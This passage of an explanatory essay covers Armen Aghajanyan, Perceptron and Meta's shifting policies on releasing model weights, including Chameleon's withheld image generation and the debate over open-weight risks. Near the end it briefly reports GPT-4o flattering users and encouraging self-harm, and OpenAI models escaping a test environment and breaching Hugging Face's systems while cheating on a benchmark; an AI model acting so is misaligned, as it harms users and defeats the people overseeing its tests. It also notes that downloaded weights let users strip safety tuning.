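# Armen Aghajanyan on open science and the release of model weights

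## Aghajanyan's work and what "open" means in it

Armen Aghajanyan is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Perceptron, a company in Bellevue, Washington, that he co-founded to build models for robots and video analysis. He described his early career to Itel.am, an Armenian technology news site. He began programming at about 12, and Misha Bilenko at Microsoft noticed a paper he wrote in his school years and offered him an internship. He then took a job at a start-up and studied part-time at university before joining a team working on language models. In 2018 he joined the research side of Facebook, now Meta.

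Aghajanyan worked at FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, which Meta (2024) says had pursued "open research" for more than a decade. His group built models that read and produce text and images within a single system. He left after nearly six years, according to VentureBeat's *Perceptron Mk1 shocks with highly performant video analysis AI model*. Perceptron, the company he co-founded with Akshat Shrivastava, dates its founding to November 2024. Shrivastava also came from FAIR, and the two were joint first authors on a Meta paper in July 2024.

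Anyone with a copy of a trained model can study it, build on it and change it, including in ways its developer would not allow. AI developers disagree about how much of their work to publish. People in this debate use the word "open" for several different practices, and a reader who does not separate them will misread Aghajanyan's record.

### Kinds of openness

*Open science* means publishing methods, results and, where possible, code and data, so that others can check and extend the work. A paper is usually the minimum. *Model weights* are the trained numbers that determine what a model does; a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion of them. People can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines and train it further. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through the developer's product or programming interface.

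The term *open source* can be confusing because people use it in two senses. In the strict sense, an open-source model comes with what people need to study, change and rebuild it, including the training data and training code. In everyday use, the phrase often means only that the weights can be downloaded. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), by Ai2, an American non-profit institute that builds AI models, distinguishes between the two. It credits open-weight models with letting people use and adapt AI, and reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Ai2 is promoting its own models here, but one of its examples shows why the distinction matters. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the training data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased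 copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress, evidence they could not have got from the final weights alone.

The licence sets what people may do with the files. A *research licence* allows downloading and study but forbids commercial use. The Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which appears repeatedly in Aghajanyan's record, similarly lets people copy and adapt the material if they give credit and don't use it commercially. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, allows commercial use. The Linux Foundation, which promotes a licence of its own, complains that many open-weight models carry either software licences not designed for AI or custom licences with restrictive terms.

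Different parts of a single release can have different licenses. Voxel51's *Isaac-0.2* (2025) documents Isaac 0.2, a small vision model from Perceptron, and lists Apache 2.0 for the code and CC BY-NC 4.0 for the weights. Under those terms, a company can use the code commercially but not the weights.

A laboratory can also publish a paper without releasing the weights. CM3leon (pronounced "chameleon"), a model from Aghajanyan's group at Meta, generates both images and text. *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), with Aghajanyan among the joint first authors, describes it in enough detail for a well-equipped rival to attempt a copy. The paper gives layer counts and learning rates for three sizes of model, and the rules for choosing the reference documents that the model sees alongside each prompt. It also reports that the headline image-quality score of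 4.88 (lower is better) depends on giving the model two such documents per prompt, and that the score worsens to 10.82 with none.

But the main text mentions no release of weights, and the training images came from Shutterstock under licence, so an outsider would presumably need a similar deal to get them. The outsider would also need the hardware, since Yu and colleagues trained the largest version on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Aghajanyan, who was working with YerevaNN, a laboratory in Armenia, had seen how a shortage of GPUs affects a research community. He told Itel.am that "One of my interns has more GPUs than all of Armenia." His remark was about Armenian research, not publication policy. Still, for a laboratory with so few GPUs, a published recipe is much less useful than published weights, which contain the result of a training run that somebody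 else has paid for.

### The release record

The table lists what was released with each of his main works. "None mentioned" means that there is no mention of a release in the work's own account of the model, though one may still have happened.

| Work | Year | Paper | Code | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder (Meta) | 2022 | Yes | Usage examples; evaluation code promised | Yes, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | CC BY-NC 4.0 (larger model) |
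| CM3leon (Meta) | 2023 | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Chameleon (Meta) | 2024 | Yes | In part | In part | Chameleon Research License |
| MoMa (Meta) | 2024 | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Isaac 0.1 (Perceptron) | 2025 | None mentioned | For running the model | Yes, 2 billion parameters | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Isaac 0.2 (Perceptron) | 2025 | None mentioned | For running the model | Yes, 1 and 2 billion parameters | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
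| Mk1 (Perceptron) | 2026 | None mentioned | No | No | Paid access only |
| Isaac 0.5 (Perceptron) | 2026 | Technical report | Training, running and evaluation | Yes, 36 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |

InCoder is a model that fills gaps in computer code. During training, its developers cut a passage out of a file, left a marker in its place and moved the passage to the end, so that the model learned to fill a gap using the text on both sides. The method came from CM3, an earlier model by Aghajanyan and others. Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) provided links to the weights alongside the *InCoder* paper. The upload history of Meta's *incoder-6B* (2022) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, shows that the files were uploaded in April 2022. In the README, Fried and colleagues included example code and promised the code for replicating their evaluations "soon".

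InCoder's licence forbids commercial use, even though the model was trained partly on code whose licences allow it. According to the project page, *InCoder code models*, the training data came to about 200 gigabytes, drawn from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow and from code under permissive licences such as Apache and MIT.

InCoder came with weights, but CM3leon apparently did not. Both used the same masking method, so the technique cannot explain the difference. Meta's reason may have been the Shutterstock agreement or the fact that CM3leon generates images, but these are guesses, as Yu and colleagues give no reason. Meta chose a middle course for Chameleon, the next model in the line. Its *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced "key components" of the model under a research-only licence.

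Aghajanyan and Shrivastava co-wrote *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) shortly before they left. *MoMa* builds on Chameleon, which turns an image into 1,024 tokens, the small units a model reads, and processes them in one sequence with the words. *MoMa* gives text tokens and image tokens separate groups of "experts", sub-networks that each handle a share of the tokens. A model with four experts of each kind reached the same training loss (the measure of its prediction error) as an ordinary model while using about 27% of the computation.

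Lin and colleagues also reported that letting tokens skip some layers cut computation further during training but made the finished model worse. In training, the router that picks which tokens to process compares all the tokens in a batch, including ones that come later in the text. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the model is generating text, so a substitute router has to predict the choices without them. In a smaller test model, random errors in more than 0.5% of the routing choices eliminated the gain, and they judged the required accuracy impractical. Publishing this failure is open science in the most ordinary sense, because other laboratories can now avoid the same problem or try to fix it.

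The lack of any mention of weights matters less for MoMa than for CM3leon, because few people would have had a use for MoMa's checkpoints. Lin and colleagues call them under-trained and too weak on images to give meaningful results on generation tasks. The training data is a bigger obstacle. They trained on the same dataset as Chameleon, and an outsider would need it to repeat their numbers.

### Perceptron's open and closed models

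Perceptron released its first public model, Isaac 0.1, in September 2025. It answers questions about images and points to objects in them. The model card, Perceptron's *Isaac 0.1*, describes it as "open-source". The file listing for Perceptron's *Isaac-0.1* includes three files of weights, the code that loads them and a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, but no training data. The licence forbids commercial use, which open-source software licences allow, so by the strict definition Isaac 0.1 is an open-weight model under a research licence. The smaller version of its successor has the same licence terms, according to the card for Perceptron's *Isaac-0.2-1B*.

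These terms fit how the company earns money. VentureBeat reports that Perceptron sells commercial licences to firms that want to run the Isaac weights on their own premises. A university could use Isaac 0.1 for free, but a factory had to pay. The free weights probably also served as advertising, though Perceptron does not describe them that way.

Mk1, Perceptron's flagship model for video analysis, is closed. The company offers it through its own programming interface and through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. VentureBeat reports a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and describes Perceptron's approach as a dual-track strategy, with Mk1 sold as a service and the Isaac weights open.

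Perceptron's Isaac 0.5, from August 2026, has 36 billion parameters, eighteen times as many as Isaac 0.1, and it controls robots as well as interpreting what their cameras see. Its Hugging Face page gives the licence as Apache 2.0, so a robot maker can build a product on the weights without buying a licence. The page also links to a technical report and a repository with code for training the model on robot actions, running it and evaluating it. The code is especially important because the weights do not currently work with the standard software for loading such models.

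Perceptron did not release the training data for Isaac 0.5, though the card's comparison of robot models marks the model as open source. The card describes 100,000 hours of robot experience from more than 35 robot systems and a million hours of general video, but it lists only manifests, or inventories, and doesn't offer the recordings. Its main scientific claim is a rule for trading cheap video against expensive teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. To reach a given accuracy in predicting a robot's actions, a model trained on 1,000 hours of general video needs about 5,900 hours of teleoperation, and one trained on a million hours of video needs about 28. Perceptron derived the rule by training models on many mixtures of data. Anyone can download the finished model and test how well it drives a robot arm, but to test the rule they would have to repeat the training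 runs on their own recordings.

Aghajanyan has published a good deal and held some things back, and what he held back changed between Meta and Perceptron. At Meta he always published a paper, but the weights followed only sometimes. Perceptron has always released the Isaac weights, though the model cards for the first two versions mention no paper. Isaac's release terms have loosened over time, but the company has kept its flagship model closed.

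It is harder to tell how far any of this reflects his own convictions. Meta decided what its researchers could release, and a paper's first author may have wanted to publish more or less than the company did. So neither the release of InCoder's weights nor the apparent absence of CM3leon's proves what he wanted. Perceptron's choices are better evidence because he runs the company. But he runs it with a co-founder and has to bring in revenue, and a chief executive with no strong feelings about open science might give away a robot model to get robot makers to build on it. The Isaac 0.5 card includes a principle, "Open models are essential to robotics progress", but it is an unsigned company statement.

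## His case for openness, and the retreat of the large laboratories

Aghajanyan has spent years publishing papers and releasing models, but he has said little about why anyone should. Most of his public comments are short posts on X, and few are easy to trace. He came closest to stating a principle in May 2024, when Meta published its paper on Chameleon. The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images* paraphrases him as calling Chameleon a first step in sharing what Meta had learned about the next paradigm for scaling up AI. He meant "early-fusion" models, which learn from text and images together from the start of training.

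### What he has said

The remark is incomplete as an argument. Aghajanyan predicts that developers will scale up early-fusion models next and says Meta will share what it learns about them, but he doesn't explain why a company that has found the next big method should tell its rivals about it. Other advocates of open science could supply a reason, but it would be their argument rather than his. The remark was brief and The Decoder paraphrased it, so the omission is not surprising.

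The promise was to share knowledge, and Chameleon itself was not yet available when The Decoder published its article, so outsiders had the paper but no model. Aghajanyan also said that the team had trained the model five months earlier and had made great progress since, so the paper described work the team had already moved past. Meta did publish more, including the MoMa paper two months later, but Aghajanyan left the company soon afterwards and no longer had a say in what it shared.

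He does not appear to have published a view on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, or on other laboratories becoming more secretive. VentureBeat's coverage gives no reason to read his departure as a protest. It reports that he announced he had "joined forces" with Shrivastava to build AI for the physical world, and it mentions no complaint about Meta's publication policy.

Perceptron's unsigned statement on the Isaac 0.5 card that open models are "essential to robotics progress" may also be meant as an argument for releasing the weights. Perceptron lists several things that robotics teams can do with the model, such as fine-tuning it on their own demonstrations or using its visual outputs inside a separate planning system. These uses show that open weights are helpful, but not that they are essential. Perceptron's own customers are a counterexample to the stronger claim,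 since VentureBeat reports that robotics companies use the closed Mk1 to turn recordings of teleoperation into training data. Robotics may advance faster with open models than without them, but the card contains no evidence for that either.

### What the laboratories stopped publishing

The large laboratories have become more secretive since Aghajanyan joined Facebook in 2018. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* describes several changes. Google DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models, and it has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers. OpenAI and other corporate laboratories increasingly favour blog posts and product launches over peer-reviewed papers. Meta announced drastic cuts to FAIR, where Aghajanyan had done his published work.

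Stanford HAI, a university institute, argues that universities should take over the role that companies are giving up, so it has a stake in making the retreat look serious. Some of the changes may also be smaller than they sound. A six-month embargo is not much longer than the five months between the training of Chameleon and the paper about it, although Aghajanyan's team presumably spent part of that time writing, whereas an embargo delays a paper that is ready to publish. Still, DeepMind's refusal to describe its leading models at all seems a bigger loss to outside researchers than the embargo.

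Stanford HAI says DeepMind adopted its new rules to keep its competitive advantage. Aghajanyan's remark does not address this concern. If early fusion really was the next paradigm, Meta had more reason than usual to keep quiet about it.

Stanford HAI calls open science a "public good", meaning knowledge that benefits everyone. One party pays for a public good and everyone else shares the benefit, so a company will usually supply one only if it gains in some other way. For several years, Meta thought it gained in this way from open science.

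### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meta had worked on AI for about a decade and reportedly felt left behind (Nover, *Why Meta opened up*). Yann LeCun, a computer scientist Meta had hired to lead FAIR, proposed making the model open. The company's lawyers warned that this could bring trouble with regulators, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun. Meta released Llama 2 that July in partnership with Microsoft.

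Nover gives several commercial reasons for the policy. Openness helped Meta recruit, especially from universities, where researchers expect to publish. It could also make Meta the default choice for developers who could not or would not pay for OpenAI's GPT-4. And outsiders would improve the model at their own expense. David Evan Harris, who once managed research on responsible AI at Meta, said the policy "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta".

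The licence limited how much Meta's largest rivals could gain. A company with 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, which is one reason Llama was open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense.

Zuckerberg made the business case himself in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, summarises the letter and quotes from it. Zuckerberg compared closed AI to the competing proprietary versions of the Unix operating system that companies once sold, and open AI to Linux, the free system that largely displaced them. He argued that if only Meta used Llama, the tools around it would not develop, and Meta would "fare no better than the closed variants of Unix". He added that Meta's business model did not depend on restricting access to model weights.

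The last point matters most. OpenAI could agree with everything Zuckerberg wrote about Linux and still keep its best models closed, because it earns money by selling access to them. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it gave up little revenue by letting people download Llama. The argument applied to Meta in 2024, and would keep applying only while Meta had no plans to sell access to its models.

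Meta also had to persuade other companies to build on Llama, or there would be no ecosystem. Joe Spisak of Meta made that case in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, an interview given two days after the release of that model, the largest Llama at the time. "If I was a founder right now, I would absolutely adopt open source," he said. The accompanying advice to founders recommends distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as a way to get a capable model without paying for a huge training run.

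### From open to closed and back

A year later Meta was wavering. CEO Insights Asia (2025) reported that leading figures in the company's new Superintelligence Lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, a large model that Meta had intended to release openly, and developing a closed model instead. Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its launch because of poor internal results. A spokesperson said that Meta's position on open-source AI was "unchanged". But in a letter about "personal superintelligence" that month, Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

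In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. People could use it through Meta's AI portal, and selected users got a private preview of a programming interface. Bender points out that this was what Zuckerberg had called a strategic mistake in 2024.

Safety may have been the reason for the change, as Zuckerberg's 2025 letter suggests, but money explains it at least as well. According to Nolan (2026), *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Llama had given Meta influence over other developers while Meta's rivals earned more by selling access, and Meta had since spent heavily on the Superintelligence Lab. A company that offers outsiders a programming interface is probably at least considering charging for it. If so, the main premise of the 2024 letter no longer held.

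Meta changed course again on August 10, 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI models, describes Glimmer as a model with 30 billion parameters under "a clean Apache 2.0 license". Apache 2.0 has no equivalent of Llama's 700-million-user rule, so in this respect Glimmer is more open than Llama was.

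On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay defending American open-source AI. By Nolan's account, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting access to the Chinese models and instead wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American developers, including disadvantages in access to training data.

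Nolan also suggests less lofty motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Openness also gave it an argument to take to Washington. These motives could disappear if Meta caught up, though they don't make Zuckerberg's points about China or concentrated power wrong.

M.G. Siegler, who writes about technology at Spyglass, was pleased to see Meta "back in the 'open' game" but noted two problems. Meta would say that it had never left, although it had, and Glimmer was weaker than Meta's own Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, and in August it gave away the smaller model while keeping Muse Spark closed.

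Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gives the timetable as "the next few weeks", while eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) refers only to "a version of" Muse Spark. Those weeks are long past, and it is not clear whether Meta kept the promise.

Even if Meta released Muse Spark's weights, it would have returned to only one kind of openness, because the weights would not show how Meta made the model. In May 2024 Aghajanyan was talking about sharing knowledge, and a company can release weights while cutting back the laboratory that used to publish its research.

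### Openness that a company can withdraw

A common objection to relying on corporate openness is that a company that releases models because it is good for business will stop when it isn't. Meta's record supports this objection. The company made the case for openness in 2024, launched a closed flagship in 2026 and reversed itself again within four months, and nothing obliged it to do otherwise.

The objection applies mainly to future models. Meta cannot take back copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, and a university that built a research project on one can keep using it. But models become outdated quickly, and a start-up that followed Spisak's advice in 2024 could not download Meta's newest model in April 2026, however much it had invested in working with Llama.

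Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux is weakest here. If one company stops contributing to Linux, the others already have the code and can keep improving it. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that training a model involves hardware and energy costs on a scale that traditional open-source projects did not face, and asks who will pay. Artzi writes that if developers of open models rely on distilling closed ones, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Chinese state support may be another source of money, though Artzi stresses that this is partly speculation. A government or an advertising company that pays for open models can decide to stop.

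Published methods are somewhat more durable than a stream of free models, because any laboratory with enough money can build on a good paper. The hardware used for CM3leon shows that this work is expensive.

The objection is a strong argument against depending on Meta or any other single company, but it less clearly shows that open weights as a whole are fragile. While Meta's flagship was closed, DeepSeek and Moonshot were releasing models that came close to the best American ones, and their success seems to have helped persuade Meta to release weights again. Competition between sponsors may sustain the supply of open models even if no single sponsor is reliable.

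### The letter of July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter in favour of open weights, appeared two weeks before Glimmer. More than 250 organisations signed it, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model from scratch, paying the highest prices for every task or being locked in to one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model after its release, but they say that prohibition is the wrong response.

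They ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a legitimate technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

The letter's signatories oppose restrictions on open weights, but none of them promises to release anything. OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their most advanced models closed, and Meta signed when Muse Spark was still closed.

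Perceptron does not appear on the August version of the list. Aghajanyan could not have appeared as an individual, because the list names only organisations. Little can be inferred from Perceptron's absence. Many small start-ups signed, so its size would not have ruled it out, but its founders may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it or been busy that week. Microsoft hosts the text, which does not indicate who was invited.

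### Perceptron's own interest

Aghajanyan has had a commercial stake in open models since he co-founded Perceptron, partly because the company builds on other companies' open weights. On the model card for Isaac 0.1, Perceptron lists two base models: Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and SigLIP 2, an image-reading model from Google. The main network of Isaac 0.5 also belongs to the Qwen family. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Perceptron would have to find another supplier or pay for much more training itself.

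Perceptron also hopes to earn money from the models it gives away. Isaac 0.5 is free even for commercial use, but its model card ends with a sales address for companies that want help running it on their own systems. A robot maker that starts with the free model may later pay for that help, or for Mk1.

The argument in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter would not work for Perceptron, which has no advertising business to support it and sells access to its best model. In that respect it is closer to OpenAI than to the Meta of 2024. It is also open to the same objection as Meta, because although anyone who has downloaded Isaac 0.5 can keep using it under the Apache licence, Perceptron makes no promise on the model card about the next version.

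## The Chameleon release of 2024

Safety concerns, as well as commercial interest, limited what Aghajanyan's teams could release. Chameleon is the best-documented case of a safety restriction on a model he worked on. Meta published the paper in May 2024 and released the weights in June, but for safety reasons it left out the model's ability to produce images.

### One sequence for words and pictures

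*ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a model derived from Chameleon, reports that most open models that could read images in 2024 were language models with an image-reading part added later. Many could describe images but not make them, and those that could make them relied on a separate image generator.

Chameleon uses one network for both text and images. It turns text into tokens in the usual way. For images, a second tokenizer replaces each small patch with the nearest match from a fixed list of visual codes, called a codebook. *Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) describes how these codes are then arranged in a sequence and joined to the text tokens. The network learns to predict each token, whether text or image, from all the tokens before it, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). When the trained model produces image codes, a decoder turns them back into pixels. The full model can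 therefore write a paragraph, illustrate it and continue writing in one pass.

This design made a partial release awkward. With a more conventional system, Meta could have published the language model and withheld the image generator. Chameleon's single network had learned to both read and produce images, so Meta had to disable image generation.

### The paper and its safety tests

Aghajanyan introduced Chameleon in mid-May, and AI News, a newsletter that summarises online discussion among AI developers, made it the lead item on May 17 (*Chameleon*, 2024). Meta had trained two versions, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. RTTNews reports that the dataset contained 4.4 trillion tokens of text, image-text combinations and sequences that mix the two, and that training took more than 5 million GPU hours. AI News gives 10 trillion training tokens, which is compatible with the RTTNews figure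 if the models went through the data a little more than twice.

The Decoder reports that human judges preferred the larger Chameleon to Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V on open-ended questions whose answers combine text and pictures. *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the comparison left out questions about charts and infographics. AI News was less impressed by the reasoning scores and complained that, before any release, readers were "left merely considering the theoretical advantages" of the approach.

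Aghajanyan said on X that month that training had finished five months earlier, which puts the end of training at around December 2023. In the part of the post that Tom's Guide quotes, he does not mention safety or a release.

The Chameleon paper reports safety tests. Meta's researchers used crowdworkers to collect 20,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers on subjects such as self-harm, violence and crime, and some of the prompts asked for images. Annotators judged 78 of the smaller model's answers unsafe (0.39%) and 19 of the larger model's (about 0.1%). An internal red team, whose job was to attack the model, then held 445 exchanges with the larger version. Seven of its answers were unsafe (1.6%), and the annotators were unsure about another 20 (4.5%).

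These rates are low. The red team's rate was more than sixteen times the larger model's rate on the crowdworkers' prompts, though it is imprecise because it is based on only seven answers. But both tests measured the model as Meta had tuned it, not how it might behave after someone else had retrained it.

### What Meta released in June

Meta partially released both versions on June 18, about six months after training ended. It had tuned them for safety, and they accepted text and images but produced only text. Meta's Hugging Face page required people to share their contact information and accept the licence before downloading the weights. The page lists the larger model as having 30 billion parameters, though the announcement gives the figure as 34 billion.

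Meta wrote that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It explained that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly, but "we recognize that risks remain". It hoped the versions it did release would encourage researchers to design new ways of detecting and mitigating harm, so that work on generative models could grow responsibly.

Meta did not name the risks, though they presumably included faked photographs and sexual images of real people. It also did not give safety-test results for the versions people could download. The hope about detection is a little odd, because a model that only writes text is of limited use for learning to recognise the pictures it would have made. Researchers could still use it to study how a model handles harmful requests that combine words and images.

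Meta was less cautious about generated music than about generated images. In the same announcement, it promised to release the weights of JASCO, a music generator, under the non-commercial CC BY-NC licence. It also released AudioSeal, which watermarks AI-generated speech so that others can detect it, on terms that allow commercial use. Meta may have thought that music was less dangerous than images, or that it had better safeguards for audio, but it did not compare the two.

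Meta's communications were not entirely clear either. The version of the announcement in its general newsroom describes Chameleon as able to take in and produce any combination of text and images. It leaves out the restriction, so people who read only that version would have expected a model that could generate images.

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) allows people to copy, modify and redistribute the model only for non-commercial research, and it also bans commercial use of the model's outputs. Anyone who passes on a modified version must do so under the same terms. Users may not remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta", which on a plain reading includes image output. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files. This gives Meta some power over a university or a company with a legal department, but much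 less over an anonymous user who got a copy from somebody else.

Aghajanyan's opinion of the compromise is hard to establish. Tom's Guide's article on the June release cites his post from May, which he wrote before the weights were available. Meta credits the paper to the "Chameleon Team", and its announcement does not name the people who decided to withhold image output. He may have supported the restriction, accepted it as a condition of releasing anything, or argued against it.

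### What outsiders built

Outsiders restored image output in about three weeks. In July 2024, Chern and colleagues released Anole, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that produces both text and pictures. They kept Meta's licence and described Anole as for research use only. They warned that they had not aligned its image generation "to ensure safety and harmlessness", and asked users to report anything worrying.

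Anole seems hard to reconcile with the clause on disabled functionality, but the licence explicitly lets researchers modify the model and share the results. Chern and colleagues thanked the Chameleon team for releasing the model, so they evidently did not see themselves as adversaries of Meta. It is unclear whether Meta objected.

Liu and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, built Lumina-mGPT, a family of models for making realistic images, on both sizes of Chameleon. The models also edit pictures, estimate depth and mark out the objects in a scene. On standard tests of how well an image matches its description, Lumina-mGPT did much better than the original Chameleon. It was competitive with SDXL, a popular image generator from Stability AI, but clearly behind that company's newer Stable Diffusion 3.

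Starting from Meta's weights, Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs in seven days, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. Meta used roughly a thousand times as much, about 5 million GPU-hours, to train its two Chameleon models, although the larger one presumably took most of that. A university could plausibly rent 32 GPUs for a week, but almost none could afford Meta's total. Liu and colleagues wrote that they used Meta's models because they had limited resources for training.

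Liu and colleagues also benefited from Meta's openness about its methods. Chameleon's developers had used a technique to keep training stable. Liu's team at first underestimated its importance, but found that their own training runs failed without it, so the open weights alone might not have been enough.

Researchers were still using models derived from Chameleon a year later. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) is about models that generate images as intermediate steps in their reasoning. Its experiments use Anole, a version of Chameleon in which outsiders had restored the image generation that Meta withheld. Anole suited the work partly because Chameleon was trained on sequences that mix text and images, and partly because using 1,024 tokens per image kept the amount of computation manageable. Many other open models described as able to both understand and generate images could produce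 only one kind of output at a time.

### Whether the restriction worked

If Meta wanted to prevent people from generating images with Chameleon's weights, it quickly failed, and it may have made matters slightly worse. Meta had the staff and data to tune image output for safety, and its own tests had included requests for unsafe pictures. The version that outsiders could use to make pictures came from a small group that had done no such tuning. If Meta had released image output itself, the default version would have had some protection, although users can often remove safety tuning from downloaded weights.

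Meta could reply that it never expected to stop determined experts. A restriction can still deter people who would misuse a model if it took no effort, and in June 2024 someone who downloaded Chameleon out of curiosity could not use it to make a fake photograph. Restoring image generation took people with the relevant skills, who released the result as a research project with a warning. The licence also kept companies that respect such terms from building Chameleon into a consumer app, where casual misuse would have been far more common.

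This defence is plausible for the first three weeks and weaker after that. Once Anole was public, a casual user needed to know only how to download and run a model, not how to train one. Meta also did not mention in its announcement any safeguard it planned to finish in the time it had gained. Neither Chern and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured misuse, so it is not known how many people the restriction deterred or whether anyone used the restored model to do harm.

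Releasing Chameleon's image output would probably have added little harm. Liu and colleagues judged Chameleon inferior to the best diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, in both image quality and the range of image sizes. People could already download several such models, including SDXL, so someone who wanted to make a harmful picture in June 2024 had better tools available. That weakens the case for withholding the image output, but it also means that the failure of the restriction probably did little damage.

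Withholding image output also limited what outside researchers could verify. The judges who preferred Chameleon to GPT-4V were rating answers that could include pictures, and nobody outside Meta could repeat that comparison with the June weights. Outsiders could test how well the model read images, which was the less novel half of the paper. They could also restore image output, as Chern and colleagues did, but they were then testing their own version rather than the one Meta had described.

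Meta's decision would make little practical difference in 2026 because of the image models released since then. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter image generator that Willison covered in August 2025, is available under Apache 2.0. Newer releases such as Mage, which TLDR AI (2026) describes as a family of models for both understanding and generating images, are small enough to train and run on modest hardware.

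## The case for restricting releases, and the evidence

Aghajanyan has no traceable public exchange with anyone who favours restricting releases. The only record of his position is The Decoder's paraphrase of his 2024 remark about sharing what Meta had learned. Published arguments for restriction are mostly about releasing weights rather than sharing knowledge, and some people who worry about releasing weights want developers to publish more of their methods.

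Some people once opposed publishing methods on safety grounds too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls objecting in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open, because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them run a frontier laboratory. But building a leading model turned out to take a huge amount of computing power as well, so people who download one can use it but can't improve on it. By the same reasoning, papers like those on Chameleon and MoMa are less dangerous than the weights of a very capable model, because a reader still needs the GPUs to build one.

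### The argument about weights

The best-known critic of open weights is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls the company the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier. Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and it published a response three days later. In that response, *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw the weights after release.

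*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problems in more detail. Its 22 authors include researchers from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, so these concerns are not limited to companies that sell closed models.

They use two OpenAI models to illustrate that a developer cannot recall released weights. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The developer of a closed model can also put filters around it, check who its customers are and cut off people who misuse it. Someone who has the weights can switch off the filters or retrain the model, and the developer will probably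 never know.

Axios quotes Nvidia's reply that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, since people also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, but it doesn't address what a developer can do afterwards. Axios also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. It describes the incident as a live test of Amodei's argument, but the models apparently escaped during testing, not because anyone had released them, so the incident supports Nvidia at least as well as Amodei.

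None of these critics asks for a ban. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Casper and colleagues think a good future would include both open and closed models. Alexander, who is neutral himself, writes in Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too. But he finds Amodei's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, a rule that permits only models without dangerous capabilities could become a ban on the best open-weight models.

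Anthropic would also benefit from fewer free competitors. Artzi finds it easy to attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's opposition to their financial model, but adds that the security and safety reasons "are not invalid".

### How long safeguards last

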